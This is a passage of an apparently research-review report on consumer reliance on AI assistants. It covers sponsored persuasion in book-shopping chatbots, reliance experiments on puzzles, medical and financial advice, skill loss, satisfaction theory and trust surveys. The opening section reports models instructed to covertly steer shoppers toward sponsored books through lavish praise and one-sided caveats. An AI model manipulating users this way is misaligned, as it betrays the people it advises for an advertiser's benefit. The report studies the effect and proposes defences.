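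Changing the AI's answer makes a large difference to what shoppers choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 2,012 regular e-book readers were asked to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search engine. Others talked to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books it retrieved as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

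| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

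The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero, because only 22% noticed any bias when the assistant was openly persuading them, and 15% when it was hiding the attempt.

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the search engine's 22.4%, but that comparison changes both the interface and the sales pitch. Moving from search to chat added only about four points, which could be chance, and instructing the models to persuade added another 34. All five models were about equally persuasive.

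The models praised sponsored books lavishly, but they also added caveats to the alternatives far more often and wrote 67 fewer words about them on average. Conversations with more of these one-sided caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Extra praise made no detectable difference, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got it. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused those choices. It does suggest a defence, and *Just Ask for a Table* reports one that fits. According to its full title, a thirty-token request from the user, which is a sentence or two, "defeats sponsored recommendations" in 12 language models. A table has the same rows for every product, which makes it harder to describe one less fully than the others.

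The experiment shows that an assistant can redirect a choice, but it doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. The sponsored titles were randomly selected from those that matched each request. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the assistant had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. In Banker and Khetani's study, by contrast, shoppers followed recommendations for chargers that were plainly worse than others on the page. Salvi and colleagues did not test how well an assistant could sell an inferior product, though sellers of such products have the most to gain from persuasion.

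After participants learned which books the shop had sponsored, they could reconsider whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. So at least some people felt differently about a book once they knew why the assistant had recommended it.

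### What a label changes

The "Sponsored" labels in that experiment lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but given the margins of error, the true effect could be anything from nothing to about 12 points. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers ran the labelled version three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. The labels may still have had a useful effect, but even a drop of about 12 points would leave the share choosing sponsored books far above the 26.8% seen with neutral descriptions.

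Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to what the assistant was saying. An advertisement beside an article is separate from the article's text. Here the labels marked specific books, but the persuasion was in the assistant's descriptions of every book, including the unlabelled ones.

*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, found that disclosing advertising did damage trust. In the study, 179 people used a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o for everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some versions of the chatbot mentioned products in their replies, chosen to suit the topic and a profile built from the person's messages. Most people who were shown these products noticed them but did not necessarily realise they were advertisements. People trusted the chatbot less when it advertised. A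 small "Sponsored" link under the replies lowered their trust further and made them less inclined to take its suggestions. Only four people clicked the link to find out more.

The two results are compatible. Tang and colleagues asked people what they thought of the chatbot and its suggestions, while Salvi and colleagues recorded which book people took. A label may lower trust without changing reliance much, especially when shoppers have little other information. The tasks also differed, because people choosing a book expect to hear about books, whereas a brand name is out of place in a cover letter.

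Labels also affect where people will tolerate an advertisement. Ai and colleagues placed the same short advertisement in 258 conversations, either before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a label. People compared the versions in pairs, giving 18,576 judgments. They tended to like an advertisement less where it was easier to notice, and labelling it shifted their preferred position towards the end of the answer. An operator that labels its advertisements therefore has a reason to put them later, where readers will pay less attention to them, even though this makes them less useful to the advertiser.

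### Whether advertising should pay for free advice

One argument for advertising is that it can keep AI assistants free to use. Salvi and colleagues note that language models are expensive to train and run, and that usage has grown faster than revenue. If every user had to pay, those with the least money would lose an adviser that can help them choose better, as ChatGPT did with theme parks. Search engines have used advertising to stay free for years, and many consumers seem willing to accept the same arrangement for AI. ASD's *AI Shopping's Two-Tier Future* describes a survey of 4,250 people in which 43% would use a free assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations, and 27% would pay for an impartial one.

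People rely on an AI assistant because its answers have been useful, so a seller who pays to influence those answers is taking advantage of the trust they have earned. Users cannot easily tell when this happens. Salvi and colleagues recall that companies in the industry once described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

The book experiment suggests that each side can be right about a different kind of advertising. Putting sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, influenced choices little more than a search engine did. If that holds for other products, an operator could fund free access this way without corrupting much of the assistant's advice. The advice became less impartial when the operator instructed the assistant to act as a salesperson.

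Shoppers chose sponsored books more than twice as often with persuasion as with placement, so an advertiser should be willing to pay much more for persuasion. Shoppers can't see the instructions that separate the two. A warning and labels nearly doubled the detection score, but only to 35%. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest going beyond disclosure by requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals and letting independent auditors inspect the instructions that assistants receive.

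## How often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

AI assistants make mistakes even when no seller has influenced them, so people who follow their advice will sometimes go wrong. People also turn down advice that would have helped, or never ask for it. Irlenbusch notes in *Human Trust in AI* (2026) that some people object to AI advice on principle, so not every refusal is an error. But where an answer is either right or wrong, researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice or reject right advice, and compare the harm from each.

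Two findings from 2024 still shape this research. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck reported that people in an experiment with money at stake followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted their own information and interests. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Following wrong advice or rejecting right advice could cause this shortfall. Poor reliance is one reason many such teams fall short, according to de Jong's *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). Both 2024 findings predate today's assistants, so they are weak evidence of how often people get bad advice now.

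### Puzzles with planted mistakes

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers secretly instructed the model to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

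| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it, if they consulted it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Final answer correct, whether or not they consulted it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without an assistant got 45.8% right.

The 79.8% figure overstates over-reliance, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, but the group without an assistant allows a rough version of the four-case table. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, so people lost about 31% of the answers they would have got right alone. Right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points, so people corrected about 46% of the answers they would have got wrong, and missed the chance to correct the other 54%. (This assumes that right advice never spoiled a right answer and wrong advice never prompted one.)

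By this estimate, people missed right advice more often than they followed wrong advice, but mostly because they didn't ask. Those who did ask rejected only 7.3% of the right answers.

Access to the assistant also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to.

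Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined part of a task, as with a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, found the right answer 19.7% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. But the researchers inferred surrender from the answers people gave, so someone who thought hard about a question and still found the AI's wrong answer convincing would count as having surrendered.

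Payment and feedback can make people more likely to reject wrong advice, though they may still follow more than half of it. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often.

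### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The four-case table leaves out people who decline to answer, though declining can be the best choice when a mistake would have serious consequences. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

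In one of the experiments, with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but lost nothing by declining.

| | No AI | AI available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

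People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake, asking the AI about 4.5 of the six questions on average instead of 5.3. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell just as sharply. In a third experiment, people's confidence in their answers rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when they could consult the AI and had no money at stake.

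Participants who couldn't remember a detail such as a uniform had good reason to prefer the assistant's answer to none if they expected it to be right about most films. But Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions so that the assistant would be wrong. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three often answered correctly, but none correctly answered the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, which current models give much less often.

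### Judging symptoms

In a study of health advice, where the stakes are higher, people's main problem was getting and using right advice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

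| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model were about as good at choosing an action as those with one, and better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which amounts to an advantage of about 13 percentage points.

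Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their scores when working alone. Alone, they received the whole description, but in conversation they had only what the user told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. This further drop of at least 34 points is at least as large as the one before it, and much larger than the 13 points by which model users trailed the control group. Missing right advice therefore seems to have hurt these users' answers more than accepting wrong advice did, at least in naming conditions.

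The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users listed 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Much of their loss was therefore what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, and trusting the models more would not have been enough.

Error counts also don't measure how much harm each error does. Two users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second answer could die, and that one case of over-reliance could do more harm than many missed chances to name a minor condition. Participants in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

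People with medical training may find it easier to get good advice from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with access to a language model chose the right main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Their training probably helped them judge which details mattered and which suggestions were plausible. But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. De Jong cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model outperformed doctors, but access to it didn't improve their diagnoses.

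### Saving and investing

It can take a lifetime to find out whether financial advice was good, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated people who followed AI advice throughout their adult lives. They first asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who earn wages, lose jobs and see their investments rise and fall. Every year from age 22 to 89, each simulated person sent GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, a request written by a survey respondent in a similar position, with the figures updated. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulated person followed the advice.

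| | What respondents do now | What happens if people follow the advice every year |
|---|---|---|
| Own shares | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of savings in equities | About 30% | About 65% |
| Have less than $10,000 | More than 20% in every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

The advice mostly moved people towards what economists recommend. Choukhmane and colleagues compared it with a life cycle model, which calculates how someone should spread spending over a lifetime when future income and investment returns are uncertain. In standard life cycle models, people should build a cushion of savings, hold a broad mix of shares and reduce the proportion of shares later in life. GPT-5.2 recommended all three. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

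But someone who followed the advice exactly would probably save too much. To reproduce this saving, the researchers had to assume in their model that people value next year's enjoyment 3.4% more than this year's (a discount factor of 1.034). In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, while in the economic model almost nobody withdrew so little. After a job loss, the advice was to cut spending by about half, roughly in line with the fall in income, even for people with enough savings to avoid the cut.

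Rejecting this advice probably harms most respondents more than following it would. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that about 40% of the people who wrote prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. Someone with no savings can lose her home when she loses her job, whereas a pensioner who spends too little misses some holidays. This comparison is a judgment, since the study doesn't put a value on either loss.

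The table also overstates the effect the advice could have on real people. The simulated people start with no debts and cannot borrow, whereas "debt" was one of the most prominent words in respondents' requests. A person with little in the bank may have known she should save but been unable to. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to respondents' actual finances, share ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points and the average equity share by about 5. They also did not test whether anyone would follow the advice. Nearly half of the respondents had asked an AI about money in the previous three months, so their current behaviour isn't simply what people do without AI.

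Two people who rely on an assistant equally can also get different advice. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that following advice based on women's requests led to nearly $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than following advice based on men's, with the same income and investment returns. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest came from the model, which recommended fewer shares when the researchers added "I am a woman" to a request than when they added "I am a man". Requests from people who had never asked an AI about money led to nearly $100,000 less wealth than requests from people who had. A cautious investor may prefer safer savings even if they lead to less wealth, but users can't see what the assistant would have told someone else.

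### When blind reliance pays

Models have improved so much that following them without checking is now often the right decision. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Whether it makes sense depends on the assistant's error rate e, the user's own accuracy u and the stakes S, the amount she loses if she gets the answer wrong:

average loss from following blindly = e × S

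average loss from deciding alone = (1 − u) × S

Following blindly is therefore better than deciding alone whenever the assistant makes fewer errors than the user. The stakes cancel out of that comparison, but they determine how much each error costs. These are invented cases:

| Assistant's error rate | User's own accuracy | Stakes | Average loss, following blindly | Average loss, deciding alone |
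|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | $100 | $20 | $40 |
| 5% | 60% | $100 | $5 | $40 |
| 5% | 60% | $10,000 | $500 | $4,000 |
| 5% | 98% | $10,000 | $500 | $200 |

In the second row, a user could sensibly take the advice without checking it. In the third, she should still prefer the assistant's judgment to her own, but not follow it without checking. A check that always gave the right answer would save her $500 on average, so it would be worth an afternoon of her time or an expert's fee. Even if the assistant's error rate fell to 1%, the check would be worth $100. The user in the last row is an expert, and would do better to ignore the assistant than to follow it without checking.

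Shaw and Nave's results support the case for high reliance. Their participants scored 71.0% with right advice, 31.5% with wrong advice and 45.8% alone. If they behaved the same way however accurate the assistant was, access to it would raise their scores as long as it was right on more than 36% of the puzzles. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%, which is 23 points higher than they scored alone but 26 points lower than the assistant. They would therefore lose far more points by using it too little than by believing its mistakes.

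That argument works best for questions users can copy out in full, such as the puzzles. When users have to describe their own symptoms, the relevant error rate is that of the advice they get, which may be much higher than the model's error rate on an exam. Bean and colleagues found several cases in which a model answered more than 80% of the relevant exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. An average error rate can also obscure particular questions that a model reliably gets wrong, as GPT-3.5 did with one car's cargo space in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment.

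### Whether unaided judgment weakens

The calculation treats the user's own accuracy as fixed, but relying on an assistant might lower it. Chess is convenient for studying this because computers can score every move a person makes unaided. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied more than 52,000 players on Lichess, a free website where players can use Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to analyse their finished games.

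Players were more likely to request an analysis of a game they had won (21%) than one they had lost (11%), although defeats seem to offer more to learn from. After adjusting for differences in motivation, Riedl and Bogert found that the analyses had no effect on players' later games on average. Without the adjustment, analysing defeats appeared to improve later games and analysing wins appeared to make them worse, but keen players both analyse more games and improve faster. The adjustment is less convincing than a randomised experiment, partly because it relies on whether a player had ever used the feature before, which may itself reflect motivation.

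Players see Stockfish's analysis after they have thought for themselves, but an AI assistant can do the thinking for them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a 12-week randomised trial that came closer to that situation. More than 200 chess students trained with a program that gave tips at key moments, and half could also ask for help whenever they liked. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, the students who could ask for help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. Students who could ask did so about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last, even though they knew they were relying on the help too much. The harm came from asking for help with problems that were hard but within their ability.

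Those students still got better at chess, so the trial shows that help on demand can slow learning, not that it destroys an existing skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) similarly found that generative AI helped students finish maths problems faster but reduced how much they learned. It contrasts this with calculators and search engines, which saved time without the same loss because students still did the reasoning. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues on the loss of an existing skill, in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies could perform worse without it.

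De Jong warns that most experiments on AI advice last a single session and so can't show whether such effects build up. Unlike students, many consumers don't want to become good at comparing laptops or pension funds. For them, the harm from a weaker skill depends mainly on whether the assistant stays available. Suppose the assistant is wrong on five of every 100 questions, and a shopper's own accuracy falls from 60% to 40% through lack of practice. If their errors are independent, she would have answered three of those five correctly before the decline and two after it. Without the assistant, she would get 60 of the 100 questions wrong instead of 40.

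## How changing expectations alter reliance

A shopper who has let her own judgment weaken needs the assistant to stay available and good. Developers often replace the model behind an assistant, usually with a better one, and users' expectations change too. Whether people like the new model and keep using it depends on how good it is and what they expect of it.

### Satisfaction and the expectation gap

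Consumer researchers have long held that people judge a product by comparing it with what they expected before they used it. Richard Oliver set out this idea, expectation-disconfirmation theory, in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). The expectation gap is positive if the product did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Oliver studied people's reactions to a flu vaccination programme and found that their satisfaction depended both on their expectations and on whether the experience was better or worse than they expected.

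Later versions of the theory add the product's performance itself. In its simplest form,

satisfaction = a × performance + b × (performance − expectation)

where a and b are positive weights that vary from product to product.

Anol Bhattacherjee applied the theory to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001), a study of why people keep using a system after they have tried it. In a survey of 122 online banking customers, satisfaction was the strongest predictor of whether they intended to keep using the service, followed by how useful they found it. Customers whose expectations had been met or exceeded were more satisfied and found the service more useful. The survey measured only intentions, so it can't show who actually kept using the service.

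### An assistant that improves while satisfaction falls

Suppose the student from the laptop example uses the same assistant for three years, and that a is 0.5 and b is 1. Performance and expectation are both percentages of right answers.

| | Answers that are right | Answers she expected to be right | Expectation gap | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70% | 60% | +10 | 45 |
| Second year | 85% | 95% | −10 | 32.5 |
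| Third year | 95% | 97% | −2 | 45.5 |

The assistant makes half as many mistakes in the second year as in the first, but her satisfaction falls by 12.5 points because her expectations rise by 35 points while its performance rises by 15. With these weights, satisfaction falls whenever expectations rise more than one and a half times as fast as performance. By the third year the assistant is nearly perfect, but she is only about as satisfied as she was in the first year, when it got three answers in ten wrong.

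A consumer may still use an AI assistant more in the second year, even if it disappoints her. In Bhattacherjee's model, usefulness affects continued use separately from satisfaction, and an assistant that is right 85% of the time is more useful than one that is right 70% of the time.

A consumer's trust in an AI should change differently from her satisfaction with it. If she believed at first that 95% of its answers were right and later learned that the true figure was 85%, her trust ought to fall by ten percentage points, and the fall would make it better calibrated. A survey that recorded only the fall would make this improvement look like a problem.

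### Setting expectations before use

The theory implies that a developer can make people happier with a flawed product by promising less. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tested this in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), using an email assistant that looked for meeting requests. The assistant was an older kind of software, not a large language model, and was only 50% accurate. One version raised fewer false alarms than the other but missed more requests. People thought the version with more false alarms was more accurate and accepted it more readily, perhaps because dismissing a false alarm is easier than finding a missed request.

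The researchers also prepared some people for the assistant's mistakes before they used it, for example by showing them a gauge of its accuracy. These people accepted the assistant more readily, although it was no better. That fits the theory, but the researchers measured acceptance as an attitude towards the product, and people can be content with an assistant without knowing which of its answers to doubt.

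Telling people how accurate a model is can also affect how much they rely on it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Vaughan and Wallach told people a prediction model's accuracy and then let them see it perform. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how much people trusted the model and how often they switched to its prediction, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy. The stated accuracy seems to act like the Beta model's starting belief, which experience then revises.

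Even a true accuracy figure may not help people use an AI's advice well. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy Affect Human Reliance on the System* (2023), He, Buijsman and Gadiraju had 281 people predict loan application outcomes with an AI's help. Explaining the system's accuracy through analogies did not lead participants to rely on it more appropriately. The researchers suspect that participants overrated their own ability at the task.

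Raising expectations can improve people's ratings of an AI instead of leading to disappointment. In a 2023 experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people talked to the same conversational AI after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who believed it cared rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with GPT-3, a 2020 model, than with a simple rule-based program. Psychologists call it assimilation when people's experience moves towards their expectations. It is probably most common where people can't measure performance. Users can see when software misses a meeting request, but they have no similar way to check whether a chatbot cares.

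### What repeated surveys show

If expectations have risen faster than AI's performance since ChatGPT appeared, people should have become less satisfied with it even as it improved. National surveys seldom measure both what people expected of AI and what they got, so they can test this only indirectly. The most useful surveys repeat the same question with a new sample each time.

AI chatbot use has certainly grown. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. The question wording changed in 2026, so the exact size of the latest rise is uncertain.

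Opinions are harder to summarise. Four American polling organisations have asked about AI repeatedly: AP-NORC (*State of the Facts 2026*, 2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) and Pew Research Center (2026).

| What people said | Poll | Earlier results | Latest result (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not very or not at all confident that AI information is reliable and factual | AP-NORC | 61% (2023), 64% (2024) | 49% |
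| Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | Quinnipiac University Poll | 22% (2025) | 21% |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% |

The first two rows concern whether AI's information is reliable, the question closest to trust as this report uses the word. On this question, Americans have either become less sceptical since 2024 or not changed their views. The 15-point fall in AP-NORC's figure is far larger than sampling error would explain, and it is consistent with the rise in acceptance across published experiments. Both polls could be right, because confidence may have risen between 2024 and spring 2025 and then levelled off.

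The other two rows are about AI's effects in general, and opinion on these has become more negative or stayed negative. In Pew Research Center's data, nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when most people first heard of ChatGPT. Young adults are an exception, as the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

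People seem to believe that AI has become more capable while worrying more about what it will do to jobs and society, so disappointment with its abilities doesn't explain this mood well. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said it was slower. Gallup found that the share who thought AI was worse than people at giving financial advice fell by six points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who thought this about medical advice fell by five. AP-NORC found that the share expecting AI to do society more harm than good rose from 44% to 52% in a year, but the share expecting it to harm them personally stayed at 26%.

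International evidence on trust is less encouraging. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. In the 17 countries also surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* links the change to growing adoption.

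The two surveys used separate samples, so nobody knows which individuals changed their minds. What people meant by "AI" had probably changed too, since few of those who answered in 2022 could have had a modern assistant in mind. Willingness to rely on AI also depends on more than whether people think its advice is good. The full report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that 65% of people across the 47 countries had faith in AI's technical ability, but only 52% had faith in its safety and ethics. Someone who thinks an assistant's answers are excellent may still refuse to rely on it because of what the company will do with her data.

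### Three commercial surveys

Companies that sell marketing or advice have published more dramatic figures. The ones that best fit the theory come from Fractl, a marketing agency. In *AI Search Consumer Trust Study*, Libert and Sachdeva (2026) report that 82% of American consumers found AI more helpful than traditional search in 2025, but only 54% did in 2026. The share who found it less helpful rose from 3% to 17%. Yet 70% said they were using AI for search more than they had a year earlier.

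Search Engine Land's *AI search adoption rises as consumer trust declines* (2026) reports that the agency Fractl surveyed 1,008 consumers in 2026 and compared their answers with those to the same question in its 2025 study. The 28-point swing between the two surveys looks like widespread disappointment with AI, but traditional search may have improved as well. Google now puts AI summaries above many of its results, so an ordinary search offers part of what people like about AI. The figure needs independent confirmation because none of the public polls found a swing that large in a year, and Fractl sells help with visibility in AI answers.

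The other two surveys seem to contradict each other. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 13,000 consumers in 12 countries or regions and found that 31% used AI at some point in a purchase, about three times as many as 18 months earlier. EMARKETER's *Trust in AI recommendations gives challenger brands a new path to credibility* gives the earlier figure as 10% in 2025. But Bank of America found that 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for 2026 holiday shopping, up from 49% the year before (Sataua, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, 2026).

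The latest figures are close together. If 72% of Americans don't plan to use AI for holiday shopping, at most 28% do, which is near BCG's 31%. The surveys differ on 2025, when BCG's figure was 10% and Bank of America's implies about half. Another BCG survey from roughly the same period found that 48% of consumers in ten countries had used or planned to use generative AI for their year-end shopping (BCG, 2025). Apparently, far more people say yes when asked about their plans than when asked what they have done, so any trend measured from 2025 is only as reliable as the 2025 figure.

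Bank of America asked its question the same way in both years, so differences in wording don't explain the 23-point change. Distrust explains only part of it. Of those who didn't plan to use AI, 26% said they didn't trust its recommendations, which is about 19% of everyone surveyed. More of them gave personal or ethical reasons (42%) or said that AI makes gift giving less personal (37%). But comparing prices isn't a very personal task, and the share planning to use AI for it also fell, from the 28% that Meadowlands Media's *Bank of America Holiday Spending Survey Shows Discounts Top Shopping Lists* gives for 2025 to 17%. A Bank of America executive suggested that some of the previous year's curiosity had worn off. The bank has no data on whether shoppers are using AI less.

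### Why use can rise while trust falls

People can have good reasons to use an adviser they don't fully trust. If the student can check a recommended laptop's battery life on the maker's website in a minute, an assistant that is often wrong still saves her from reading about 40 other laptops. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 49% of Americans said they could trust AI's information "only some of the time", while the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in a year. Someone who accepts an assistant's answers to easy questions but checks its answers to harder ones could truthfully say they trust it "only some of the time".

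New users can also lower average trust without anybody changing their mind. Suppose ten enthusiastic users rate their trust in an assistant at 8 out of 10, and then 30 more cautious people join and rate it at 5. Use has quadrupled and average trust has fallen from 8 to 5.75, though each person trusts the assistant as much as before. This matters most for surveys that include only users. MarComm News' *Personal AI Adoption Rises Sharply, But So Does Concern* (2026) describes one by the consulting firm Prophet, in which 30% fewer users than in 2024 believed they would come to rely on generative AI for most daily decisions. People who started using it since 2024 may never have believed this, which could explain some of the drop.

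People have very little choice about some of their AI use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. A person who distrusts AI will still see the summary when she looks up a shop's opening hours, and she may well act on it.

Finally, a low score can result from how an organisation calculates trust. McKinsey's *Consumers don't trust AI advice. They turn to it anyway* reports a trust level below 40% for generative AI. It describes its index as the percentage of people who trust a source minus the percentage who don't. On that index, a score of 40 could mean that 70% of people trust AI and 30% don't.

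### Why fast improvement spoils calibration

A user can match her trust to an assistant's accuracy only if she sees enough of its errors to estimate how common they are. As assistants improve, she sees fewer. If errors are independent,

chance of seeing no error in n answers = (1 − error rate)ⁿ

| Error rate | No error in 20 answers | No error in 100 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
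|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 598 |

These figures assume that she recognises every error, so real users need longer.

Suppose a developer replaces a model that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time. A user who remembers the old model's mistakes may keep distrusting the new one. If she thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 10% or 2%, and then gets 20 right answers in a row, she should be about 85% sure that the model has improved. But she gets this evidence only if she keeps asking questions. At five questions a week, she would need about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the new model's errors, and by then the developer may have replaced that model too.

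Other users will stop checking too soon. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people use each model. Those who see no error in the first 20 answers stop checking, and the rest keep checking every answer. With the old model, about 122 people stop, and each accepts about ten wrong answers in the next 100. With the new model, about 668 people stop, and each accepts about two.

| | People who stop checking | Wrong answers they accept in the next 100 each |
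|---|---|---|
| Old model, 10% wrong | 122 | About 1,220 |
| New model, 2% wrong | 668 | About 1,340 |

So people can end up accepting slightly more errors from a model that makes a fifth as many. They also make about 55,000 fewer checks, which may be well worth 120 extra mistakes if they are asking about films. A check that costs $1 of someone's time is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $10 with the old model, or more than $50 with the new one. People who stop checking altogether after a run of good answers also stop checking advice about their pensions, where a mistake could cost much more than $50.

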